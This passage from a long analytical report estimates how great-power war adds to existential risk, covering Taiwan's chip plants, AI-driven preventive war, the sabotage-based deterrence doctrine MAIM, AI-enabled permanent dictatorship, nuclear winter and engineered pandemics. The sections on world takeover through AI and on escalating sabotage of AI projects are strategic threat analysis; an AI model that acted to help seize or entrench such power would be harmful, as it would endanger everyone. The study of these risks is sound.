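Two other outcomes would favour China. McGuire and Ottinger note that if Taiwan fell without much of a fight, China might take over TSMC's plants mostly intact. Or China might use a blockade to extract concessions, and the United States might relax its chip export restrictions as part of a settlement. Either outcome could narrow the gap between the two countries in AI without delaying AI much. A long, destructive war, by contrast, might set China's chipmaking back by a decade.

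Yadav and Reason caution that a shortage of the newest chips would not necessarily prevent the development of advanced AI, because a government willing to pay up to 10 or 20 times the cost could train it on older chips. They also expect Western developers to take more risks if China looks competitive.

A chip shortage could use up computing power that a country might otherwise hold in reserve for safety. In *AI 2027*, the American government merges several companies' computing power so that the leading project can slow down without losing its lead. A commenter on the Taiwan post pointed out that a war might force this merger earlier, to make up for missing chips. If the leading project later found signs that its AI was dangerous, it would have no spare computing power left to let it pause and keep its lead.

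#### Whether an agreement becomes more likely

One of McGuire and Ottinger's commenters also questioned their assumption that an invasion would make agreement on AI less likely. The usual reasons for that assumption are strong. Each side would trust the other's promises less, and politicians who proposed a deal with a recent enemy would badly damage their standing at home.

But a shortage of chips could make an agreement easier to design. If only a few plants could produce advanced chips, inspectors could count the chips more easily, and countries that already could not race at full speed would give up less by promising not to. A slower pace would also leave more time to negotiate before either side had a system it considered decisive. These advantages would fade as new plants opened, so the first years after a war would matter most. The hostility left by the war seems likely to outweigh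 them, unless the war ended in a settlement that both governments wanted to preserve.

### Whether a nuclear war would protect humanity from AI

A large nuclear war could delay AI much longer than the loss of Taiwan would, because it might destroy data centres, power stations and chip plants in several countries. At McAleese's rate, a 20-year delay would lower AI risk by 20 percentage points, so one could argue that even a terrible war might save humanity from a worse AI catastrophe.

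The argument that delay lowers risk requires the survivors to use the extra time well. A nuclear war would probably set the world economy back a long way but leave a large part of humanity alive and most technological knowledge intact, so people could still build advanced AI eventually. The surviving powers would probably fear each other more and have stronger reasons to rush towards a technology they expected to make them safer. Safety research, which needs wealthy institutions and international exchange, might recover later than military research.

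Having seen one technology kill hundreds of millions of people, the survivors might instead fear the next one and try hard to prevent another disaster. This seems more likely if they regarded the war as an accident than if they blamed an enemy, in which case they might conclude that they should have been stronger. They might also set up a world government to avoid repeating the war. That could make AI easier to control, but the government would itself be dangerous if it became tyrannical.

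Nobody has evidence from a comparable event, so an estimator should allow for both reactions. They should not value a 20-year delay after a nuclear war at 20 times a peacetime year, since that assumes 20 years of normal safety research.

### When delay would reverse the estimate

Even if delaying AI reduces risk, the delay lowers the total estimate only if a war happens before AI arrives. Fear of war doesn't destroy chip plants, and it might speed up AI development. The benefit of delay can therefore offset some of the harm from war itself, but none of the harm from rivalry.

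The next table adds a delay to the small and large effects from the previous section. In the small case, war adds one point of AI risk and fear of war adds 0.1. In the large case, war adds ten points and fear of war adds two. The delay lowers AI risk by two points whenever war comes before AI.

| | AI in 4 years (6% chance of war first) | AI in 14 years (14% chance of a recent war) |
|---|---|---|
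| Small effect, no benefit from delay | +0.15 points | +0.23 points |
| Small effect, with delay | +0.03 points | −0.05 points |
| Large effect, no benefit from delay | +2.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Large effect, with delay | +2.4 points | +2.8 points |

War's contribution to risk through AI changes sign only in the small case with the longer timeline. The two-point benefit from delay hardly matters if war and rivalry make developers much less careful. But if developers would be about as careless in peacetime as in wartime, the delay can cancel war's contribution or make it slightly negative. This is more likely with the longer timeline because a war has more time to happen before advanced AI is developed.

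The table probably overstates the benefit of delay, because it assumes that every great-power war would cut off Taiwan's chips. A war between Russia and the United States in Europe might leave Taiwan's plants running and still make both governments more willing to deploy unsafe AI. If only half of the wars before AI caused a useful delay, the average benefit would fall from two points to one, and the small case with the longer timeline would turn positive again, at about 0.09 points.

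## War during and after the arrival of transformative AI

So far, this report has treated war as an outside disruption to AI development. AI could also cause a war, either while it is transforming the world or afterwards. If transformative AI arrives soon, most of the chance of a great-power war before 2050 falls after its arrival, so anyone estimating war's contribution to existential risk must also judge how AI would change the chance of war.

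### Why rapid AI progress could lead to war

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an existential risk researcher, argues that nuclear war or another all-out global war will become more likely during an AI takeoff, the period in which AI automates scientific and technological research. Military technology would change much faster than it does now, and some of the conditions that keep the peace might disappear. Nuclear powers might no longer have any arrangement that they all prefer to fighting, or their leaders might fail to find one in time.

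His argument builds on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational governments ever fight. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 from the fighting itself. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon gave three reasons they might fight anyway. A government may not trust the other side to keep the deal, governments may hide how strong they are, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

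AI could do the most damage by undermining trust between countries. Suppose countries A and B are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. A is about to build AI that will raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 95%. Today A offers B 40, which is more than the 50 − 20 = 30 that B would expect from a war. Next year, A will expect 95 − 20 = 75 from a war, so it will demand at least 75 and B will get 25 or less. B can foresee this, and would do better by fighting now. Both countries would prefer the original deal to a war, but A cannot prove that it will still honour the deal once it is ahead.

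States usually keep their promises partly because others can punish them later if they don't. Cotton-Barratt points out that a state with effective control of the world would have no punishment to fear. If new technology favoured attackers, even a country that was clearly ahead might strike a weaker rival before the rival could build something dangerous.

Faster progress would also give governments more to hide. A state with a secret weapon cannot demonstrate it on a small scale without helping its enemies copy or counter it, so those enemies may wrongly believe they could win. States may also overestimate a rival's secret research and attack out of unfounded fear. Fearon considered disputes over things that cannot be divided a minor cause of war, and Cotton-Barratt thinks they will probably remain one.

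Leaders may also misread events, because they would have to react within months to technologies that nobody has fought with, under great stress and with no similar period to learn from. Cotton-Barratt also worries that a frightening transition could strengthen national pride, which would make it harder to accept a settlement that gave an international body some power over AI.

He doesn't estimate how much more likely war would become. As a crude starting point, he suggests that a takeoff might be as likely to cut the chance of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. These possibilities don't cancel out, because applied to the 1.5% yearly chance of great-power war used earlier, they give 0.15% and 15%, which average about 7.6%. Over a two-year transition, the chance of war would be about 14% instead of 3%. Anyone who thinks a large fall is more likely than a large rise would get a lower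 figure, but it would drop below 3% only if the fall were much more likely.

### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. A state might start one over transformative AI to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to get one's way across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage and use it to destroy their state, they might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

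Even a major shift in power does not always lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both went on to build large nuclear forces.

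Fearon himself doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), he argues that the leader in AI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. The attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Nobody could test its thousands of steps together in advance, so even an extremely capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. A rival facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle in small nuclear devices.

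In the earlier example, if B can still retaliate after losing most of a war, A's losses from fighting might be 90 instead of 20. Even with a 95% chance of winning, war is then worth only 5 to A, far less than the 60 it gets from the deal. A therefore has no reason to break its promise, and B has no reason to strike first. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the steps states take to protect their weapons could be dangerous. He thinks the greater danger would come in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

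But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it. A government that wrongly expects a rival to become invincible has the same motive to attack as one that expects this correctly.

Patell and Guest list three things such a government would have to believe: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use this advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If Chinese leaders thought each had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, they would put the risk of all three at 12.5%. If American reassurance lowered the third probability to 20%, their estimate would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse choice.

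Reassurance is difficult. Patell and Guest explain that a government with aggressive plans could make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them after it had won. A sincere government might be replaced, or might change its mind once it had the power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. But the promise might not need to last forever. If China expected to catch up in five years, it would need to trust the United States only for that long.

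Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways these pressures could lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They found war relatively more likely if a state was trying to preserve its monopoly on advanced AI than if it was trying to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly would know that the technology worked and might already have better weapons. If they are right, the danger would continue after the first country succeeded and might peak in the months or years before the second one caught up.

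Experts disagree about whether a faster transition would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks most of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so moving through it quickly and openly could help. Miles Brundage thinks speed causes disasters because competitors cut corners. A shorter transition leaves fewer years in which a war could start, but it lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk doesn't rise enough to cancel the benefit. Two years at 8% a year are about as dangerous as five years at 3%, and more dangerous than five at 2%.

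### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of attack to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and they think states that understand this will hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would object whether or not the project was safe, because its builders would endanger everyone if they lost control of the AI and could dominate everyone else if they kept it.

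The sabotage would start with spying and could then escalate in steps:

1. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of an AI system.
2. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
3. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
4. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cheaper methods should work. They argue that a state could not easily protect its AI project, since missiles can destroy data centres above ground and building them underground could take three to five times as long. To stop sabotage from turning into a wider war, they recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

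*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers such a standoff possible by default, and notes that the threat alone might make countries police themselves. If so, fear of war would lower AI risk. Suppose AI risk would be 12% without any threat of attack and 10% with it. Guaranteeing peace between the great powers could then raise AI risk by as much as two percentage points, unless the guarantee also made it easier to agree on limits. Estimates that count only how fear makes developers careless omit this effect.

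There are strong reasons to doubt that the threat would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure from intelligence reports when to attack, since there is no obvious threshold. And a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block a strike, which gives both countries a reason to hurry.

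Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to watch each other with near paranoia and stand ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and there is always a chance that one of them does not. The arrangement would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. But the paper points out that racing also raises the risk of escalation, so rejecting MAIM doesn't remove the danger.

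Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of the criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and that analysts in both countries understand how important AI is. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this, treating sabotage as self-defence against a bid for dominance.

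The reply is convincing about spying and secret sabotage, which states would probably attempt under any doctrine, but much less so about restraint. A secret attack that delays a project by a few months may not deter anyone, while an attack large enough to stop the project could start a war. An estimate of war's contribution therefore depends mainly on how often governments would move from hacking to bombing, which depends on how much they think they would lose by waiting.

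### How far leaders believe in a decisive lead

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people in American policy circles came to believe during the Biden administration that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a proposal from a congressional advisory commission on China for a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They warn that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would respond before it was finished.

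In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs about as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes wants the American government to consider in advance whether it would use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, drew attention to the call for the government to start preparing. Stokes acknowledges that strikes could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea "the height of recklessness".

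The think-tank report shows that people with government experience now discuss such strikes openly, though it is not government policy. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was already at war and is much weaker than the United States, so the attacks provide little evidence about whether a great power would start a war over AI.

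The people who would make the decision show less sign of alarm. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese thinking suggest that experts there expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best system, and not a sudden defeat. Mueller thinks that China may be content to follow closely and copy what works. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A commercial breakthrough could therefore alarm them even if the American government was not involved.

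Mazarr made this assessment before November 2026, when forecasters moved the expected date of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. He accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change leaders' minds. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for government advisers, because RAND's research suggests that preventive war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, but keeping them ignorant of it would also be dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making AI infrastructure resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. That could help whatever leaders believe, although a rival might see the preparations as cover for a bid for dominance.

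An estimator can chain these judgements together. The last column of the table below gives the chance that fear of a decisive lead causes a great-power war during the transition, on top of the risk from other causes.

| | Leaders believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead | They then attack its AI projects physically | The attack leads to a great-power war | Added chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
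| Little alarm | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Great alarm | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the top row is closer to what Mazarr and Burdette and Demelash describe. An analyst who prefers the bottom row needs a reason to expect leaders to change their minds, such as a visible jump in AI abilities or a rival announcing a crash programme. For comparison, the constant yearly rate gives a 3% chance of war from all causes over two years.

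### Weapons and armies after the transition

Transformative AI could speed up all military research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, from weapons that would undermine it, such as sensors that reveal the position of every submarine. But inventing a weapon takes less time than building and deploying it in large numbers, so a war in the first year after transformative AI arrives might still involve mostly familiar weapons, while one a decade later could be far more destructive.

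Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers must cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. If both sides could hack each other's computer systems, neither would be confident that its plans would work, which might discourage attacks. The situation is more dangerous if only one side can disable the other's communications and also protect its own. That side might hope for a quick victory, at least over territory that its rival does not consider vital.

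Automated armies could also change the politics of war. 80,000 Hours notes that leaders sometimes choose war because they stand to gain while citizens and soldiers suffer the harm. If fewer soldiers died, citizens might object less. A ruler with automated forces would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order, which would make it easier to start a war and, after a victory, to hold on to power.

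### A victor that never loses power

In his 2022 model, Clare estimated a 1% chance of a totalitarian takeover after a great-power war and a 1% chance that such a takeover would last forever, for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. He used a strict standard for permanence, under which no other system of values could survive anywhere or ever return.

Advanced AI could raise both chances. Totalitarian states have often been vulnerable when a leader died, and Clare mentions that AI rulers or much longer human lives could remove that weakness. A state could also use AI to watch everyone at once and identify opponents before they organised. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and compare a country that had the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

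The table starts from Clare's figures and raises one or both. The last column uses his 35% chance of a great-power war by 2100.

| | World takeover after a war | Rule becomes permanent | Risk if there is a war | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's figures | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0035% |
| AI makes rule easier to keep | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
| AI makes takeover and rule easier | 10% | 50% | 5% | 1.75% |

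The bottom row alone slightly exceeds Ord's 1.67 points for war's whole contribution. Its plausibility depends mainly on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that even a huge lead in AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another, takeover remains very unlikely and the middle row is more plausible. If AI can disarm a nuclear power, takeover becomes much easier. The same systems would probably help the victor stay in power, so the chance of takeover and the chance that it lasts are likely to rise together.

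A permanent dictatorship could arise without a war. A ruler might use AI to seize power at home, or one country might grow so rich that others gradually came under its control. A guarantee of peace between the great powers would not prevent either, so neither counts towards war's contribution to existential risk. World domination achieved by threatening war does count, because the threats would not work if war were impossible.

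War can also stop a tyranny from spreading, as the Second World War did. An estimate of war's contribution to existential risk should therefore subtract the risk that war prevents by allowing resistance to a regime that is becoming permanent. This also makes it less clear which policies are safe. In Clare's example, a relatively responsible state that cuts its army to reduce tension might make war less likely, but might also make a worse government more likely to win if war came anyway. The second effect hardly matters in his original model, because permanent domination is so improbable there, but in the bottom row of the table, who wins could matter about as much as whether there is a war.

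### Whether safe AI would make later wars less likely

For the purposes of Ord's 10% estimate, an AI system is safe if people keep control of it. There is a good case that such systems would help prevent wars. They could forecast the results of a conflict more accurately, leaving governments with fewer false hopes of winning. Cotton-Barratt argues that the benefits of AI are large enough that countries could share them in a way that leaves each one better off than a war would. He thinks countries would need to share power as well as wealth, because many people value influence for its own sake.

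AI could also help with the problem of trust. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI inspectors that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke an agreement, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets they saw. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave. If rivals could verify that the systems followed such rules, they might be able to make the kind of promise that country A could not make in the earlier example. In the best case, governments could reach a settlement that permanently ended great-power war.

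The opposing argument is that a government would need reliably controlled AI to dominate others. A government that expects to lose control of its AI has a reason to stop developing it, and its rivals have some hope that it will. Once the technology is safe to use, that reason disappears and the technology becomes more valuable. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's argument also pointed out that an AI built to share a leader's values might reinforce that leader's prejudices, and so give well-reasoned advice based on false assumptions.

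Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war may depend on the order of events. Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to grow before anyone has AI tools that are effective and trusted enough to reduce them. That suggests a higher risk of war during the transition and possibly a lower one afterwards. If AI arrives at the end of 2030 and the yearly chance of great-power war is 1.5%, the chance of at least one such war in the following 20 years is 26%. It would be 3% if AI-assisted agreements cut the yearly chance to 0.15%, and 46% if AI doubled the yearly chance to 3%.

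These possibilities weaken the claim that war matters mostly through AI when AI is dangerous. Powerful AI could make war more likely and more destructive even if the risk of losing control of it is close to zero. Someone who becomes more optimistic about controlling AI should therefore lower their estimate of the harm from careless development, but may need to raise their estimate of the harm from wars fought over AI or with it.

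### Counting a catastrophe that needed both AI and war

If an American lead in AI frightened China into attacking, and the war that followed permanently destroyed civilisation, the catastrophe would have depended on both the AI lead and the war. Estimates of AI's contribution to existential risk and estimates of war's contribution should both include it. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about a losing power that releases a biological weapon in desperation. Preventing the war or controlling the weapon could prevent that disaster.

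An existential catastrophe from a war that AI causes should count towards both the risk from AI and the risk from war, so adding the two estimates counts it twice. Suppose ten of 100 equally likely futures end in an existential catastrophe. In five of the ten, people lose control of AI in peacetime. In two, a war unrelated to AI destroys civilisation. In the other three, AI causes a war that causes the catastrophe. The risk from AI is then 8% and the risk from war is 5%, which add up to 13%, although the total risk is 10%.

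Ruling out war would prevent the last two kinds, so war's contribution is 2 + 3 = 5 percentage points. Ruling out advanced AI would prevent 5 + 3 = 8 percentage points. The two contributions add up to 13 points, more than the total existential risk of 10%, because the three futures that needed both war and advanced AI are counted twice.

The sum can also be too low. Suppose that in two of the ten futures a war destroys civilisation, but AI would have done so a few years later without the war. Removing only one of the dangers would not save these futures. The next table compares the two examples.

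| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes that need only AI | 5 | 5 |
| Catastrophes that need only war | 2 | 3 |
| Catastrophes that need both | 3 | 0 |
| Catastrophes that either would cause without the other | 0 | 2 |
| Total existential risk | 10% | 10% |
| War's contribution | 5 points | 3 points |
| AI's contribution | 8 points | 5 points |
| Sum of the contributions | 13 points | 8 points |

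An analyst who needs shares that add up to the total could split the three joint catastrophes in the first example equally, which gives 3.5 points to war and 6.5 to AI. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not measure the benefit of preventing war, which is five points if the danger from AI is unchanged and two if someone else has already removed it.

Making AI safe would prevent the five peacetime catastrophes, but it might not prevent any of the three wars, because a rival could fear a safe and powerful system as much as an unsafe one. An analyst who defined AI risk as loss of control and set it to zero would therefore overlook all three wars if they concluded that war no longer added any risk through AI.

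## What remains when AI risk is low or distant

People leave AI out of an estimate of war's contribution for two reasons. Some think AI will be safe however carelessly governments build it. Others think AI will be dangerous but will arrive after the period their estimate covers. Both groups still have to count nuclear and biological weapons, but they should not expect to reach the same number.

### Safe AI and late AI

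If AI is safe, war can't add to existential risk by making AI developers careless, though states could still fight over AI or use it to build weapons. The simplest split of Ord's estimate leaves 0.67 percentage points for dangers other than AI, and how much of that remains depends on what safe AI does. If the threat from nuclear and biological weapons is spread evenly over a century, about 12% of it comes before 2038. Safe AI that arrived that year and soon ended the threat would cut the 0.67 points to about 0.08. If it offered no such protection, all 0.67 points would remain.

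If dangerous AI arrives late, nothing shortens the period of exposure to other weapons, so their risk counts for the whole century. The estimated effect of war on AI risk depends on the year the estimate ends. If AI arrives in 2090, an estimate that ends in 2075 includes no AI risk. A war in 2060 could still leave governments less able to handle AI 30 years later, but the estimate would miss that harm. An estimate that runs to 2120 would include it, provided the war's effects last long enough.

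Some effects of war last for decades. 80,000 Hours points out that most of the world was autocratic before the Second World War, and that the victors built international institutions around liberal values. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the five main Allied powers of 1945. Other effects, such as a shortage of chips, fade within years. The table is based on the assumption that a war in 2040 would add five points to AI risk if AI arrived immediately afterwards.

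| Time for the war's effect to halve | Points left when AI arrives in 2090 |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.16 |
| 25 years | 1.25 |
| 50 years | 2.5 |

The longer the time between a war and a later existential risk, the harder it is to know even whether the war raises or lowers that risk, since a war can also stop a tyranny from spreading.

### From war to nuclear extinction

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from nuclear war combines two guesses, which he explained to Wiblin and colleagues. He gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours puts the total risk at 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's estimate. Clare's 2022 work estimates an intermediate step, the chance that a large nuclear exchange causes a severe nuclear winter. He lowered researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 11% to about 5% because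 the underlying climate research is controversial.

Putting these figures in one chain shows what each total implies:

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A great-power war breaks out this century | 35% | Clare |
| It becomes a full-scale nuclear war | 14% | Implied by Ord's 5% |
| The nuclear war causes a severe nuclear winter | 5% | Clare |
| The winter causes extinction or lasting collapse | 4% or 40% | Implied by 0.01% and by Ord's 0.1% |

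The first three steps multiply to about 0.25%. Reaching Ord's 0.1% would require 40% of severe nuclear winters to end humanity's potential, and Ord doesn't believe that. He thinks New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could probably keep an industrial society going, partly by fishing, even if they could no longer import microprocessors. He was also struck that the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not expect it to cause extinction, although the astronomer Carl Sagan did.

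Most of Ord's 2% covers risks that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so other mechanisms may remain undiscovered. A future arms race could also produce arsenals ten or a hundred times larger, in which case radioactive fallout alone might threaten everyone. That worry has grown since 2020. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026.

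80,000 Hours attributes half of its 0.01% estimate of existential risk from nuclear weapons to a major conflict. Ruling out great-power war could remove more than that half, because a false alarm that led Russia and the United States to destroy each other's cities would also be a great-power war. An accident could have led to such a war in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a navigation error took an American spy plane into Soviet airspace and both sides sent up fighters, the American ones with nuclear weapons. Through nuclear weapons, war therefore adds between 0.005 and 0.01 percentage points of existential risk on the 80,000 Hours estimate, and at most 0.1 on Ord's.

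### What recent research changes

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews each step from nuclear explosion to famine. Two of its assumptions imply less smoke than those in older studies. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, whereas many older studies assumed tens of thousands. The committee also thought each side would probably fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve, while some older studies assumed it would fire everything.

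A study of what would burn points the other way. Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *COMBUST*, mapped the burnable material in American buildings, their contents and cars. They found 15 to 23 tonnes per person, with a central estimate of 20.8, where earlier nuclear winter studies had assumed 11. If smoke rose in proportion to both the warheads used and the fuel available, the two corrections would nearly cancel for an older study that had assumed 11 tonnes and the use of whole arsenals:

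50% × (20.8 ÷ 11) = 95%

However, smoke may not increase in proportion to fuel. Single-family houses hold about 16 of the 20.8 tonnes, and high-rise buildings and skyscrapers only about a tenth of a tonne. Smoke cools the climate for years only if it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. That usually requires a firestorm, in which many fires merge under one powerful column of rising air. Fires in areas with less fuel on the ground may instead spread as a moving front, as wildfires do.

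Researchers disagree most about whether firestorms would form. According to *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory find them highly unlikely even where there is plenty of fuel. Those at the Livermore laboratory did not estimate how likely firestorms are, but found a significant probability that any firestorm would carry soot high enough. Hiroshima had a firestorm whose plume reached the stratosphere, and the Los Alamos model cannot reproduce it. That is a reason to doubt the most reassuring results, though a single city built largely of wood is weak evidence about modern Chicago or Moscow.

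Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at laboratories that design nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike influences their scientists' judgement. That may be so, but resolving the disagreement requires better fire models. The National Academies committee considered climate models fairly robust and knowledge of fires much weaker, and recommended that several teams run the same scenarios and compare results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

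*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* models six nuclear wars that produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. The largest, between the United States and Russia, would kill more than 5 billion people through hunger, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. That estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and adapt little. Other researchers, who assume continued trade and a rapid switch to hardier crops and new foods, think people could prevent many of these deaths, perhaps all. To prepare for such a war, a team at Penn State University has proposed storing kits of fast-growing seeds suited to the cold, according to PreventionWeb's *Simulating unthinkable*.

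Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Newer studies raise the estimated harm, but not to a level much closer to extinction. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes simulations in which a regional war disrupts the climate worldwide for years.

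None of this research measures how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction or permanent collapse, which is where Ord and 80,000 Hours differ most. Rodriguez considered a disaster that left only 800,000 people alive. If they lived in 80 separate groups and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent, but a long winter could starve many of them at once. Even if some people survived, civilisation might not recover. Ord has met people who are 99.9% sure that it would recover from a collapse, and others who are 90% sure that it would not.

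If the new fuel figures doubled the chance of a severe nuclear winter, from 5% to 10%, the 80,000 Hours total would rise from 0.01% to at most 0.02%. For someone who leaves AI out of the estimate, biological weapons matter far more.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 30 times his figure for nuclear war. If ruling out great-power war removed only a tenth of that pandemic risk, the reduction would be 0.33 percentage points, over three times his entire estimate for nuclear war.

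Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000. Humanity has survived natural diseases for about 2,000 centuries, and a pathogen gains nothing by killing every host. A person designing one might want exactly that. Ord described three possible sources to Wiblin and colleagues:

- Scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and it escapes. Ord thinks this accounts for little of the risk, because the result is usually only somewhat worse than the natural disease.
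- A state develops a pathogen as a weapon. It has far more money and expertise than a terrorist group, but it also has a population of its own to protect.
- A cult or terrorist group tries to kill everyone. Such groups are weak today, but the technology is spreading. Ord said that students could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR about a year after its invention.

He guessed that more of the century's risk comes from such groups than from states. That single sentence seems to be the only published judgement on the question. War's share is smaller than the states' share, because a state might keep a weapons programme for reasons other than war. The next table multiplies Ord's 3.33% by guesses at the states' share and at how much of that share a secure peace would remove.

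| Share of pandemic risk owed to states | Part of it that disappears without great-power war | War's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.17 points |
| 25% | 50% | 0.42 points |
| 40% | 75% | 1.0 points |

80,000 Hours' lowest estimate puts the risk from biological weapons in a great-power war at 0.005%, about 670 times lower than Ord's figure for all engineered pandemics. Part of the gap exists because 80,000 Hours counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly, while Ord's figure would also include a peacetime leak from a weapons laboratory. The two may also disagree about how easily a pathogen could kill everyone. Outsiders can hardly settle that, because Ord said he left quite a lot out of his book for fear that a convincing account of how an engineered pandemic could cause extinction might help someone start one.

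Peace would help in ways that the table leaves out. When Ord gave the interview, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Secret programmes are hard to detect, and states that did not fear each other might accept more intrusive inspections. Tighter control of dangerous pathogens would then also make it harder for terrorists to obtain them. Fear can even make a state want a weapon because others are trying to ban it. Before the Second World War, Japanese planners reasoned that weapons the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good.

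Many accidents would happen even without great-power war. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a badly maintained pipe at a British research site and infected livestock. After repairs the laboratory got its licence back, and the virus escaped again two weeks later.

### Whether past wars make the remainder negligible

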